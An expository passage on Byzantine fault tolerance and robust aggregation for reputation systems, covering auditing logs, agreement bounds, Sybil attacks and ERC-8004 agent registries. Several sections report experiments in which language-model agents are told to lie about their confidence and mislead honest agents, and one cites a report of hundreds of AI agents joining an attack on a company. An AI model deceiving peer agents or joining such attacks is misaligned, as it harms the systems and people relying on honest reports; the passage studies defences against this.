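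Suppose A tells B "good" and C "bad", and keeps two versions of its log to hide this. B and C send an auditor the signed log hashes they received from A, and the auditor asks A for its log. No single log can match both hashes, so the auditor can prove to anyone that A cheated. An honest party never signs two conflicting hashes, so nobody can frame it. If A refuses to hand over its log, the other parties mark it as suspected.

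Detection takes only $f+1$ auditors for each party, since at least one of them must be honest, and it works whatever fraction of the parties are liars. But it comes too late for a buyer who has already paid, and Haeberlen and colleagues accept that it isn't enough when the damage is serious and irreversible. It also deters liars only if being exposed harms them. PeerReview requires identities backed by certificates, and a liar who could easily open a new account would have little to fear.

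Auditors also replay the log to check that each message follows from what the party had seen. This won't catch a false review, because the witness itself records its experience with a seller as an input to the log. If it records ten failed deliveries that never happened and reports them to everyone, the log is consistent and the witness passes the audit.

### When too many servers lie

The two-thirds requirement returns, even with signatures, if messages can be delayed indefinitely. Li and Mazières explain why in *Beyond One-third Faulty Replicas in Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems*. Suppose a marketplace keeps its reviews on $3f+1$ servers, and an attacker may control $f$ of them. The attacker's servers may never reply, so the system has to act on $2f+1$ replies. But the $f$ servers that didn't reply may be honest ones with slow connections, so $f$ of the replies may be lies. The other $f+1$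 replies are just enough for an honest majority.

Ordinary agreement protocols guarantee nothing once $f+1$ servers are corrupt. With four servers, an attacker who controls two could invent reviews that nobody wrote or erase ones that buyers have already read.

Li and Mazières designed a protocol called BFT2F to limit the damage when between $f+1$ and $2f$ servers are corrupt. Users sign their requests, so the attacker still can't invent reviews by honest buyers. But the attacker can stop the system or *fork* it, which means showing different users different histories. Some buyers might see the latest complaints about a seller while others don't. Users from different forks can discover the attack by comparing what they have seen.

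How much this helps depends on the use. In Li and Mazières's example of a campus with electronic door locks, an attacker might keep using a cancelled card for a while, but couldn't open doors that the card never opened. With a bank, an attacker who has \$1,000 could withdraw it once in each fork. For railway signals, a fork could cause a crash. Reviews seem closest to the door locks. A dishonest seller could hide new complaints for a few days, long enough for one profitable fraud but not for repeated fraud over a long period. No protocol that keeps running when $f$ or fewer servers fail can keep even these guarantees if more than $2f$ are corrupt.

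### Agreeing on numbers

Lamport and colleagues show that agreement is no easier when the askers only need similar numbers. Suppose three shops, one of them a liar, had a protocol that kept the honest askers' records within 10 points of each other, and within 10 points of A's rating if A is honest. A could use it to send a verdict by giving a rating of 0 for "bad" or 60 for "good". An asker who records 10 or less decides "bad", and one who records 50 or more decides "good". An asker with a number in between copies the other's decision, and if both are undecided they choose "bad".

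If A is honest, both askers get the right verdict immediately. If A is the liar, both askers are honest and their numbers are at most 10 apart, so they can't reach opposite verdicts. The three shops would therefore have exact agreement despite one liar, which is impossible.

With enough honest parties, approximate agreement is simple. In each round, every party collects everyone's numbers and adopts their trimmed mean, dropping the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest. Suppose three honest parties hold 50, 60 and 70, and a liar sends 100 to the first, 60 to the second and 0 to the third. After one round, the honest parties hold 65, 60 and 55. If the liar sends the same numbers again, the honest values span 5 points after the next round. They never leave the original range of honest ratings.

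Staying within the honest range is harder with several attributes. Suppose three witnesses describe a seller's complaints. The first says they are all about late delivery, the second says damage, and the third says missing goods. One of the three may be lying, and the answer must be a mixture of the honest reports. If the first witness is lying, the answer can't include any late deliveries. Likewise, it can't include damage if the second is lying, or missing goods if the third is. An answer that is safe in all three cases would have to exclude every type of complaint, but the shares must add up to 100%. No such answer exists, even though two of the three witnesses are honest. Taking the median of each share separately gives 0% for all three, which would describe a seller with no complaints.

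Mendes and Herlihy, and separately Vaidya and Garg, worked out the general requirement in 2013. With $d$ independent attributes, a group needs at least $(d+1)f+1$ parties to tolerate $f$ liars, or $(d+2)f+1$ if messages can be delayed indefinitely. Without signatures, it also needs at least the usual $3f+1$. For ten attributes, fewer than one party in eleven can be a liar. Signatures don't remove this limit, because each witness in the example tells everyone the same thing.

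Few reputation systems need a guarantee this strict. It matters when an answer that isn't a mixture of the honest reports would be useless, such as when each report proposes a way to divide a budget. For ordinary ratings, a small error in any direction is usually acceptable, and a spectral filter can keep the error small for any number of attributes.

### When not everyone can talk to everyone

In a large network, each party hears only from its neighbours. LeBlanc and colleagues studied a local version of trimming for this case in 2013. Each party discards up to $F$ of its neighbours' numbers that are above its own and up to $F$ that are below, then averages the rest with its own. The method aims to withstand up to $F$ liars among each honest party's neighbours.

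Trimming can also discard honest information. Suppose there are two groups of ten honest people, and one group has seen a 90% success rate while the other has seen 30%. Each person talks to everyone in their own group and to one person in the other. If $F=1$, each person discards the one report from the other group because it is the most extreme, and the groups never agree. This happens even though the network is well connected by the usual measure, since splitting it in two would require removing ten people.

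The relevant measure is *r-robustness*, introduced by LeBlanc and colleagues and restated in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026). A network is $r$-robust if, for any two separate groups, at least one group has a member with at least $r$ neighbours outside that group. Local trimming can discard $2F$ neighbours, so the network should be $(2F+1)$-robust for information to keep spreading. With $F=1$, the network in the example should be 3-robust, but it is not, because each person has only one neighbour outside their group.

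When messages are signed, agreement no longer requires more than two thirds of the parties to be honest. Lamport and colleagues show that honest parties can agree despite any number of liars, as long as chains of honest parties connect them, because each party passes on the signed originals.

### Language-model agents that only have to agree

The protocols above assume that honest parties follow instructions exactly. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether language models can reach agreement by talking. Each agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50 and has no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, each agent shows all the others a proposed number and a reason for it, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. A run succeeds if all the honest agents end with the same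 number and one of them started with it.

They ran 600 games without any liars, using groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents based on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Only 41.6% of the games succeeded, with a rate of 67.4% for the larger model and 15.8% for the smaller. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Warning the Qwen3-14B agents that there might be liars reduced their success from 75.4% to 59.1%.

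The $3f+1$ bound does not explain these failures, because without liars the agents could have succeeded every time by switching to the lowest number proposed in the first round.

Berdoz and colleagues put one to four liars in a group with eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, with 25 runs per setting. They report that even one liar sharply reduced the success rate. Most of the failed runs timed out, and the liars rarely got the honest agents to settle on an invalid number. Some of the timeouts may be due to the voting rule. With four liars, the eight honest agents are exactly two thirds of the group, so a single honest agent that holds back its vote can keep the game going.

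The liars had to send everyone the same message, so they couldn't tell different agents different things, which is the tactic that makes a majority of more than two thirds necessary. The agents therefore did worse than the classical limits require, even though their setting was easier than the one the theory assumes. The experiment used only two models from one family and one set of instructions for liars, so stronger models may do much better. Developers who need agreement can let ordinary software run a standard protocol and use the models only to form opinions.

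### Can one honest agent outvote six liars?

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that groups of seven agents can reach the right answer when six of them, or 85.7%, are Byzantine. If the answers depended only on the agents' reports and the six could lie freely, this result would contradict the one-half limit.

However, the six "malicious" agents were weaker models given the same helpful instructions as the strong one, and weren't told to lie. In one version, the "honest" agent was GPT-4o-mini and the six "malicious" ones were GPT-3.5-turbo. Each test used ten questions, chosen so that the strong model tended to be right and the weak one wrong.

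In the first experiments, the weak models were often right. On school maths problems, between 63% and 71% of the seven agents' answers were correct before they exchanged any messages. If all six Byzantine agents had been wrong, only 14% would have been correct. So on average four or five of the seven agents started with the right answer, and a majority vote might have done well too.

Zheng and colleagues then asked each agent to state its confidence, and gave more weight to confident answers. On the maths problems, the group's answer was right 90% to 100% of the time. They also tested whether the agents would respond appropriately to harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game. On these questions, fewer than a third of the initial answers were right, and the group's final answer was right only 20% to 40% of the time.

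In the most impressive result, which used a different method, the group's answer was always right even though all six weak agents were wrong on every question. Zheng and colleagues ran the models on their own computers and read the activity of their internal layers. A simple classifier, trained on answers marked as right or wrong, used this activity to predict whether each agent's answer was correct. Its predictions were right 84% to 95% of the time on test data. The group then chose the answer with the highest predicted confidence.

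This doesn't break the one-half limit, because the classifier supplies trusted evidence. Somebody marked the training answers, and the agents couldn't tamper with the readings of their internal layers. A real liar would refuse to let the asker take those readings, or might send false ones.

### A liar who claims to be certain

Lee and colleagues tested the version that relies on stated confidence against an agent that lies about it. In most of their experiments, seven agents included four strong ones, two weak but honest ones, and one liar. The liar gave a weak model's answer and claimed a confidence of 1. They compared this with their own method, *Self-Anchored Consensus*, in which agents ignore each other's stated confidence:

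1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It reads its neighbours' answers and scores those too.
3. It discards up to $F$ of the lowest-scoring answers, but only ones that score below its own.
4. It answers again, using the remaining answers and their scores, and repeats the process.

Liars gain nothing from an answer that scores badly, so agents only need to trim from the bottom. An $(F+1)$-robust network is then enough, whereas trimming at both ends takes a $(2F+1)$-robust network.

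The table shows the percentage of the strong honest agents' answers that were correct before and after six rounds of discussion in which every agent could talk to every other. The starting figures differ slightly because the agents answered the questions again for each method.

| Questions | Strong model | Liars | Weighted by stated confidence | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harder maths problems | GPT-4o-mini | 1 of 7 | 81 → 50 | 81 → 78 |
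| 30 common-sense questions | GPT-5 | 1 of 7 | 85 → 17 | 83 → 82 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 1 of 7 | 68 → 47 | 68 → 72 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 of 7 | 78 → 0 | 74 → 67 |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 of 7 | 100 → 10 | 100 → 93 |

A method that supposedly withstood six faulty agents out of seven failed badly against a single agent that lied about its confidence. On AIME, a school mathematics competition, the lying agent caused every strong agent to end up with a wrong answer to every question.

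Self-Anchored Consensus did far better, but it rarely helped the strong agents. On the HMMT competition problems, they had solved everything before the discussion and lost 7 points by consulting the others. Weaker honest agents gained more, with their accuracy on MATH-500 rising from 42% to 55%. The method makes 91 calls to a language model for each question.

The strong agents always outnumbered everyone else, so these experiments don't test what happens when strong agents make up less than half of the group. The liars also didn't try to write convincing wrong solutions, and they didn't send different answers to different agents. Lee and colleagues note that an overconfident agent may give low scores to correct answers and discard them.

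Above all, the method needs questions that agents can judge for themselves. In one of Zheng and colleagues' problems, a man sold 86 geckos last year and twice as many the year before, and the agent must find the total. An agent that hears "258" from one witness and "172" from six others can add the numbers and see that 258 is right. But it can't calculate whether a seller delivered last month's orders, so the one-half limit applies to that question however capable the model is.

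## What can be done when nobody knows how many witnesses lie?

Many of the rules described so far, such as the trimmed mean, Krum and the midpoint rule for yes-or-no reports, require knowing how many witnesses lie. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions via ℓ0 Minimization* (2020) notes that the corrupt share is typically unknown in practice.

If honest witnesses always agree, the reports give a minimum number of liars. Suppose six of ten witnesses call a seller good and four call it bad. All the honest witnesses must be in the same group, so at least four witnesses are liars. There could be six, or even ten, since a liar may tell the truth to look honest. In general, if the largest group in agreement contains a share $s$ of the witnesses, at least a share $1-s$ are liars.

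With three or more possible verdicts, the reports can even prove that most witnesses lie. If 40% of the witnesses say that a seller's main fault is late delivery, 35% say damage and 25% say missing goods, at least 60% are lying.

The reports can never prove that fewer than half of the witnesses lie, because liars can produce any set of reports that honest witnesses could. If ten witnesses all praise a seller, they may be satisfied customers or the seller's friends.

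Even the lower limit disappears if honest experiences vary enough. When each witness reports a single order, 60% good reports is what a seller with a success rate of 0.6 would get without any liars. Longer histories help because the success rates that honest witnesses report vary less. If each witness has placed 100 orders, 60 witnesses reporting rates near 0.9 and 40 reporting rates near 0.5 can't all be honest unless the seller treats some buyers better than others.

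### What a wrong guess costs

An asker could guess what share of the witnesses lie, but if the guess is too low and the rating scale is open-ended, the estimate can be very wrong. In the earlier example with ten ratings, three liars each reported 1,000 for a seller worth 60, and a trimmed mean that allowed for only two liars returned 218.

Overestimating the number of liars can hide real problems. Suppose 100 buyers honestly report their losses. Ten lost \$1,000 each and the rest lost nothing, so the average loss is \$100. A reputation system that allows for ten liars by dropping the ten highest and ten lowest reports would discard every real loss and estimate the average loss as zero.

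For yes-or-no reports, the worst error can be calculated exactly. The next table shows the midpoint rule's worst error for different guesses of the share of liars, assuming that 20% of witnesses, chosen at random, are liars. It ignores sampling error and treats estimates below 0 as 0 and those above 1 as 1.

| Assumed corrupt share | Worst error |
|---|---|
| 0 (the plain average) | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 0.167 |
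| 0.2 (correct) | 0.125 |
| 0.3 | 0.188 |
| 0.4 | 0.250 |

An asker who assumes that 40% of witnesses lie does worse here than one who ignores the possibility of lying, so assuming more liars is not always safer.

The median tolerates any share of liars below one half, and using it doesn't require guessing that share. If nobody lies and ratings are normally distributed, the median needs about 57% more witnesses than the mean for the same precision, which is a modest increase. But it is useless when each witness gives a single yes-or-no report, and it would miss the ten buyers who lost \$1,000.

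*Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) tested how much estimators depend on the assumed share of corrupt data. The true share was 20%, and the assumed share ranged from 1% to 46%. Most estimators performed almost the same across that range, but PGD did worse when the assumed share was too low. Some filters are insensitive to the assumption because they keep removing data until what remains no longer looks corrupt, so a low guess makes them take more, smaller steps.

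This result is only partly reassuring. The estimators tested included a trimmed mean, and a mean that trims only 1% at each end fails when 20% of witnesses lie by reporting enormous numbers. The simulated corruption was probably milder than the worst case.

### Adapting to an unknown share

An asker can try many guesses at the corrupt share and compare the answers. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, prove that this works for any robust estimator with a guaranteed limit on its error whenever the real corrupt share is no higher than the assumed one. The limit must not shrink as the assumed share rises.

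Suppose an asker runs such a rule four times on the same ratings, with these results:

| Assumed corrupt share | Estimate | Guaranteed error | Possible true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 62 | 20 | 42 to 82 |
| 20% | 55 | 8 | 47 to 63 |
| 10% | 52 | 4 | 48 to 56 |
| 5% | 61 | 2 | 59 to 63 |

The asker starts with the highest assumed share of lying witnesses and works down as long as all the ranges overlap. The ranges for 40%, 20% and 10% have the values from 48 to 56 in common, but the range for 5% contains none of them, so the asker stops at 10% and returns any of those values.

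The clash also proves that more than 5% of the witnesses lie. Otherwise all four guarantees would hold, and the true value would be in all four ranges.

If the real share is 20%, the guarantees for 20% and 40% both hold, so the true value is in both ranges. The asker's answer is also in both ranges, because the asker worked down to 20% or lower. The answer and the true value are each within 8 points of 55, so the answer is wrong by at most 16 points. The same reasoning applies to any real share, so the error is at most twice what the rule would have guaranteed if the asker had known the share.

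No method that uses only these estimates can improve on a factor of two. Suppose a rule returns 0 with a guaranteed error of at most 1 when it assumes many liars, and slightly more than 1 with a tiny guaranteed limit on the error when it assumes few. If there are few liars, the truth may be 1, so the answer has to be close to 1. But if there are many, the truth may be −1, and the same answer is wrong by about 2, twice the guaranteed limit.

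When a reputation has many attributes, it can be difficult to find a point where all the ranges overlap. Jain and colleagues also give a simpler method that only compares the distances between estimates, but its error bound has a factor of three instead of two. Neither method needs many runs. If each assumed share is 1.1 times the next, about 40 runs cover the shares from 40% down to 1%. *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024) builds on this work in the more general setting of learning a whole distribution.

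For yes-or-no reports, the overlap method gives the plain average. The range for each assumed share of liars contains the ranges for all lower shares, so the ranges always overlap and the asker can lower the assumed share to zero. With 20% liars, the average's worst error is 0.2, which is 1.6 times the floor of 0.125.

However, the asker doesn't find out how accurate its answer is. The error is at most twice the guarantee for the real share of lying witnesses, but that share is still unknown. A buyer who wants a success rate of at least 0.7 and gets an estimate of 0.8 therefore can't tell whether to buy.

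The method also requires the real share of liars to be below the original rule's breakdown point, which is always less than one half. If 95% of the witnesses agree on a false rating of 90, every run will return a rating close to 90, and nothing will look wrong.

Finally, the asker has to know how much honest reports vary. Suppose 90 of 100 buyers report no loss, and ten report losing \$210. The ten may be lying, in which case nobody lost anything, or everyone may be honest, in which case the average loss is \$21. An asker who knows either the corrupt share $\varepsilon$ or the honest standard deviation $\sigma$ can get the error down to the order of $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. That is zero in both cases, because $\sigma=0$ in the first and $\varepsilon=0$ in the second. A rule that achieved this without knowing either number would have to return both \$0 and \$21 for the same reports. Jain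 and colleagues use an example like this to prove that no rule can adapt to both unknowns at once.

### Replacing the share with probabilities

An asker who can't put an upper limit on the number of liars may still have some idea of how likely each witness is to be honest. Wang and colleagues, who proved which honest sets one rule can protect, use these probabilities to measure a rule's safety. They call a rule *ε-robust* if its probability of a wrong decision is at most ε, whatever the liars report. That bound is written $\delta$ here because $\varepsilon$ already stands for the corrupt share.

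To find $\delta$, the asker adds up the probabilities of the honest sets for which the rule is not safe. In each of those cases, some combination of reports from the liars forces a wrong decision. The asker assumes the worst case, in which the liars send those reports, and so doesn't need to predict what they will say.

Majority rule with an odd number of witnesses is safe when more than half are honest. If each of five witnesses is independently honest with probability 0.7, at least three are honest with probability 0.837, so $\delta$ is 0.163. With eleven witnesses, the probability of an honest majority rises to 0.922. The same figures apply if the asker picks its witnesses at random from a large crowd in which 70% are honest.

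| Chance that each witness is honest | 1 witness | 5 witnesses | 11 witnesses | 101 witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.450 | 0.407 | 0.367 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.683 | 0.753 | 0.98 |
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.837 | 0.922 | over 0.99 |

When each witness is less than 50% likely to tell the truth, consulting more witnesses and following the majority makes the asker less safe. If that likelihood is 45%, an asker who follows one witness is safe 45% of the time, but one who follows a majority of 101 is safe only about 16% of the time. If there are only two possible verdicts, tossing a coin is better than either method because it is safe 50% of the time.

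The arithmetic resembles Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, which shows that the majority vote of fairly reliable jurors becomes more reliable as the jury grows. Condorcet used the chance that a juror is right, but a liar can choose how often to be right, so Wang and colleagues use the chance that a witness is honest. Their figures are therefore minimums, and the asker does better whenever a liar tells the truth.

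### Following the most probable honest set

Majority rule ignores differences in how trustworthy witnesses are. Under *Most Probable Realisation*, the asker considers every set of honest witnesses that could have produced the reports and believes the members of the most probable set.

Suppose Ann is honest with probability 0.9, and Bob and Carol with probability 0.7 each. Ann says "good" and the other two say "bad". The probability that only Ann is honest is $0.9\times0.3\times0.3=0.081$, and the probability that only Bob and Carol are honest is $0.1\times0.7\times0.7=0.049$, so the asker believes Ann. If a fourth witness, Dan, is also honest with probability 0.7 and says "bad", the probabilities become 0.024 and 0.034, so the asker believes the other three.

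Wang and colleagues prove that no rule has a lower $\delta$ than this one when the witnesses' honesty is independent. But the improvement can be small. With these four witnesses, the rule is safe 91% of the time, while always believing Ann is safe 90% of the time.

If every witness is honest with probability above one half, the rule is the same as *log-odds weighted voting*. Each witness's vote has the weight

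$$w_i=\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that witness $i$ is honest, and the verdict with the largest total weight wins. Using natural logarithms, Ann's vote has a weight of 2.20 and the others' votes 0.85 each. Two of them can't outvote her (1.69), but three can (2.54). The weights work because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities.

The formula gives a negative weight to any witness whose probability of being honest is below one half. This has the same weakness as believing the opposite of what a known liar says. In an example from Wang and colleagues, three witnesses are honest with probabilities 0.65, 0.60 and 0.42. When the first two disagree, the third can decide the outcome by voting for the verdict it wants to defeat. Most Probable Realisation ignores the third witness and follows the first.

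The asker rarely knows the probabilities exactly and has to estimate them. *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies this case, where each probability is a witness's chance of reporting correctly, and assumes that the estimates are right on average. The accuracy the asker expects is then also right on average, and the loss from not knowing the true probabilities is small. Adding witnesses hardly changes this loss. Overestimating a witness usually does more harm than underestimating one.

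A single set of estimates can still make the asker less accurate. Suppose three witnesses are right with probabilities 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, but the asker estimates 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8. With the true values, the asker would always follow the third witness and be right 90% of the time. With the estimates, it follows any two witnesses who agree and is right only 79% of the time. Liars can also keep the estimates from being right on average. For example, a witness who tells the truth until a large sale will look more reliable than it is.

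### When witnesses share a fate

How much extra witnesses help depends on whether they lie independently of one another. Suppose there is a 70% chance that all the witnesses are honest and a 30% chance that one seller has bribed them all. Majority rule is then safe 70% of the time, whether there are five witnesses or five thousand.

Partial dependence between witnesses also limits how safe majority rule can be. Suppose that 80% of sellers don't tamper with their reviews, and each of their witnesses is honest with probability 0.85. The other 20% pay for reviews, and each of their witnesses is honest with probability 0.1. On average, a witness is honest with probability 0.7. But majority rule is safe with probability 0.780 for five witnesses and 0.798 for eleven, and adding more witnesses can't raise it above 0.8. If the witnesses' honesty were independent, it would approach 1.

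AI agents may be especially likely to fail together when they run on the same model or can influence each other. The evaluation organisation METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents on one message board joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. This shows that misconduct among AI agents can exceed half of a group, although these agents were not witnesses and were a small part of the tens of thousands launched.

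Most Probable Realisation can fail when one witness's honesty depends on another's. Suppose there is a 40% chance that only Ann is honest, a 30% chance that only Bob is, and a 30% chance that only Bob and Carol are. The most probable honest set is Ann alone, so the rule always follows her and is safe 40% of the time. Always following Bob would be safe 60% of the time. The rule fails because it picks the single most probable honest set, even when several less probable sets include the same witness.

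It remains optimal if adding a witness to an honest set never makes the set less probable. Without that condition, the asker must find the most probable family of honest sets in which every two sets share a witness. Wang and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard.

The proof shows that a fast method could also find the largest group of points in a network that are all linked to each other, which is an NP-hard problem. Each point becomes a possible honest set, and each link becomes a witness who belongs to the two sets at its ends. Two sets then share a witness exactly when a link joins their points, so a family of sets in which every two overlap corresponds to a group of points that are all linked.

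This matters only when the asker considers many possible honest sets. With ten such sets, it can check all 1,024 families of them. For harder cases, Wang and colleagues tried several shortcuts on groups of 3 to 11 witnesses with randomly generated probabilities. A search that started with one family and kept improving it generally did best. Most Probable Realisation was usually somewhat worse, and majority rule was clearly the worst. Real collusion is unlikely to look like random probabilities, so the ranking could differ in practice.

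They also found that a rule that uses chance can beat every fixed rule. In their example with eleven witnesses, all are honest with probability 0.12, exactly ten with probability 0.55, and exactly four with probability 0.33. Every set of honest witnesses of a given size is equally likely. Under the best fixed rule they give, the asker believes any ten witnesses who agree, or any four who agree if they include witness 1. This rule is safe 79% of the time. The asker can instead choose at random among the verdicts with at least four supporters. Eleven witnesses can't give three verdicts four supporters each, so when only four are honest, the asker has at least an even chance of picking their verdict. Overall, this rule is right at least 83.5% of the time.

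### When identities are free

All of these calculations treat each witness as a separate party. If one party can create as many accounts as it likes, it can choose what share of the witnesses lie. A seller with 100 honest reviewers can outnumber them with 101 fake accounts. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed that, without a central authority, such attacks are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions about how equal the participants' resources are and how well they coordinate.

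An asker could give every identity a puzzle at the same time, so that one ordinary computer couldn't answer for a hundred witnesses. But a liar with a hundred times as much computing power could still pass as a hundred witnesses. If the asker tested the identities at different times, even an ordinary computer could solve the puzzles one after another.

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of the papers it covered either recommended certified identities or offered no solution. It describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate the attack, but the certifying authority must somehow ensure that each party gets exactly one identity.

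A more sophisticated score doesn't solve the problem either if it depends only on who vouches for whom. An attacker can copy the entire network, creating one fake identity for each real one and the same links between them. The copy of the most trusted witness then has the same position as the original, so it gets the same score. Cheng and Friedman published a similar proof in 2005. Preventing this requires treating some identities differently from the start, for example by measuring trust outwards from people the asker already knows.

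### What current agent registries do

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a public standard that lets AI agents look up unfamiliar agents before dealing with them. It keeps identities and ratings on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company runs. An earlier version required each reviewer to get signed permission from the agent it was rating. A dishonest agent could still have authorised its own fake reviewers. The text stated that Sybil attacks were still possible and left the problem to future services that would rate the reviewers.

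*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the standard's deployments on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. More than 170,000 agents had registered, and reviewers had submitted over 150,000 ratings. A reviewer needed no deposit, no registration and no previous dealings with the agent. Only an agent's registered owner or operator was barred from rating it, and an owner could get round that by opening a new account.

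Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil identities by tracing who first funded each reviewer's account and flagging groups of reviewers with the same first funder.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
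| Median cost of one rating | \$0.055 | \$0.0042 | \$0.0027 |

One company may have good reasons to run many accounts, so shared funding doesn't prove lying. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Still, the groups often gave long lists of agents the same few scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

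The standard's built-in summary is a plain mean, and a rating can be as large as $10^{38}$, so one rating can move an agent's score anywhere. Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median or trimmed mean, limiting the values and capping each reviewer's influence. These changes would stop the simplest attacks. But a median fails once more than half of the ratings are false, and rated agents on Base have only 4.3 ratings on average. Five fake ratings would outnumber those and cost about 1.4 cents, plus the cost of funding the accounts.

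The standard also lets an asker restrict the summary to reviewers it trusts. This would be a defence if the asker knew whom to choose, but Xiong and colleagues note that the services meant to rate reviewers don't exist yet.

### Weighting by stake or identity

Xiong and colleagues also recommend making influence expensive. For example, reviewers could put down a deposit, or *stake*, that they lose if someone successfully disputes their rating. If a reviewer's weight is proportional to their stake, splitting the money among a hundred accounts gives the reviewer no extra weight. The one-half limit then applies to the amount of money staked instead of the number of accounts.

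An account's weight has to be exactly proportional to its stake. If it were the square root of the stake, one account with \$10,000 would have a weight of 100, but splitting the same money equally among a hundred accounts would give them a total weight of 1,000. Weights that rise faster than the stake would instead reward liars who pool their money.

Suppose 1,000 honest reviewers stake \$10 each. An attacker needs more than \$10,000 to outweigh them, whereas 1,001 fake ratings at Base's median price would cost about \$2.70. But the attacker gets its stake back unless someone proves that it lied, and at 5% annual interest, tying up \$10,000 for a month costs about \$42. Most of the protection therefore comes from the threat of losing the stake, and that threat requires a way to find out what really happened.

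They also propose weighting ratings by how much the reviewer has paid the agent. Between 98.7% and 100% of the ratings on each blockchain come with no proof of payment and no link to a task. Requiring payment would stop reviewers who have never bought anything. It would do less to stop a seller who uses fake customers to buy from itself, because the money comes back and the seller pays only fees.

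Xiong and colleagues also suggest limiting the total influence of each group of reviewers who share a funding source or a verified identity. Attackers who knew about the funding test could fund their accounts from many unconnected sources. Verified identities are harder to multiply, so the corrupt share would depend on how many people lie rather than how many accounts they open. But a seller can still pay real people to lie, and they would all pass the identity check.

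## What can still be learned when most witnesses lie?

Even when most witnesses lie, their reports can rule out some answers. Suppose a seller's main fault is late delivery, damage, missing goods, wrong items or overcharging. An asker consults 100 witnesses and knows that at least 30 are honest, so up to 70 may lie. Forty blame late delivery, 35 blame damage, and the other 25 are split among the remaining faults. All the honest witnesses name the true fault, so it must have at least 30 votes. The asker can't tell whether it is late delivery or damage, but can rule out the other three.

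How much an asker can learn this way depends on how many answers are possible and whether the liars coordinate.

### How much one report reveals

Wang, Muller and colleagues (2015) study a single report in *Using Information Theory to Improve the Robustness of Trust Systems*. In their model, a witness has dealt with a seller $n$ times and seen between 0 and $n$ successes. The asker considers all $n+1$ counts equally likely. With probability $\alpha$ the witness is honest and reports the count it saw. Otherwise it reports a number from the same range, using a strategy that can depend on what it saw.

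They measure the asker's uncertainty by its *entropy*,

$$H(X)=-\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x).$$

A witness with four orders has five equally likely observations, so the asker's uncertainty about what it saw, measured as entropy, is $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. The *information leakage* of a report is the average amount by which it reduces this uncertainty. If $O$ is what the witness saw and $R$ is what it reported, the leakage is $H(O)-H(O|R)$, where $H(O|R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after the asker reads the report. The leakage is zero exactly when the probability of each report does not depend on what the witness saw.

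The threshold given earlier for objective ratings, 1 divided by the number of possible verdicts, also applies here. With $n+1$ possible reports, liars can reduce the leakage to zero if and only if

$$\alpha\le\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

To see why the honest share must be this small, suppose the leakage is zero, so reports don't depend on what the witness saw. An honest witness who saw three successes reports three, so the report "three" has a probability of at least $\alpha$ in that case, and therefore in every other case too. The same is true of each of the $n+1$ possible reports. Their probabilities add up to 1, so $(n+1)\alpha$ can't exceed 1.

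If the honest share is small enough, the liars can give every number a probability of $1/(n+1)$ whatever the truth is. Honest witnesses already give the true number a probability of $\alpha$. The liars report it just often enough to raise that to $1/(n+1)$, and they supply all the reports of the other numbers.

The threshold is 50% for a witness with one order, 20% for a witness with four, and 1% for a witness with 99.

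### Why liars must sometimes tell the truth

Suppose that only 10% of witnesses are honest and that each witness reports how many of its four orders succeeded. If the liars always choose evenly among the four false numbers, a witness reports the true number 10% of the time and each false number 22.5% of the time. A report of three successes is then evidence against three. To remove this clue, the liars must tell the truth about 11% of the time, so that witnesses report each number 20% of the time.

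Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a card game. There is one ace, one king and one queen, and the highest card wins. Alice holds the king and asks Bob what he has. If Bob always lies and says "queen", Alice knows that he has the ace. Bob can keep her uncertain only if he sometimes tells the truth.

When the honest share is above the threshold, the true number appears too often for the liars to hide it completely. The best they can do to hide what they saw is never to tell the truth and to choose each false number equally often. Wang and colleagues call this the *level strategy*. They prove that it is optimal with Jensen's inequality, which here means that favouring some false numbers over others would only give the asker more to work with. The leakage is then

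$$\log_2(n+1)+\alpha\log_2\alpha+(1-\alpha)\log_2\frac{1-\alpha}{n}.$$

With five possible numbers and 30% honest witnesses, a single report provides 0.041 of the 2.32 bits needed to identify the correct number. A report can therefore carry almost no information even when the honest share is well above the threshold.

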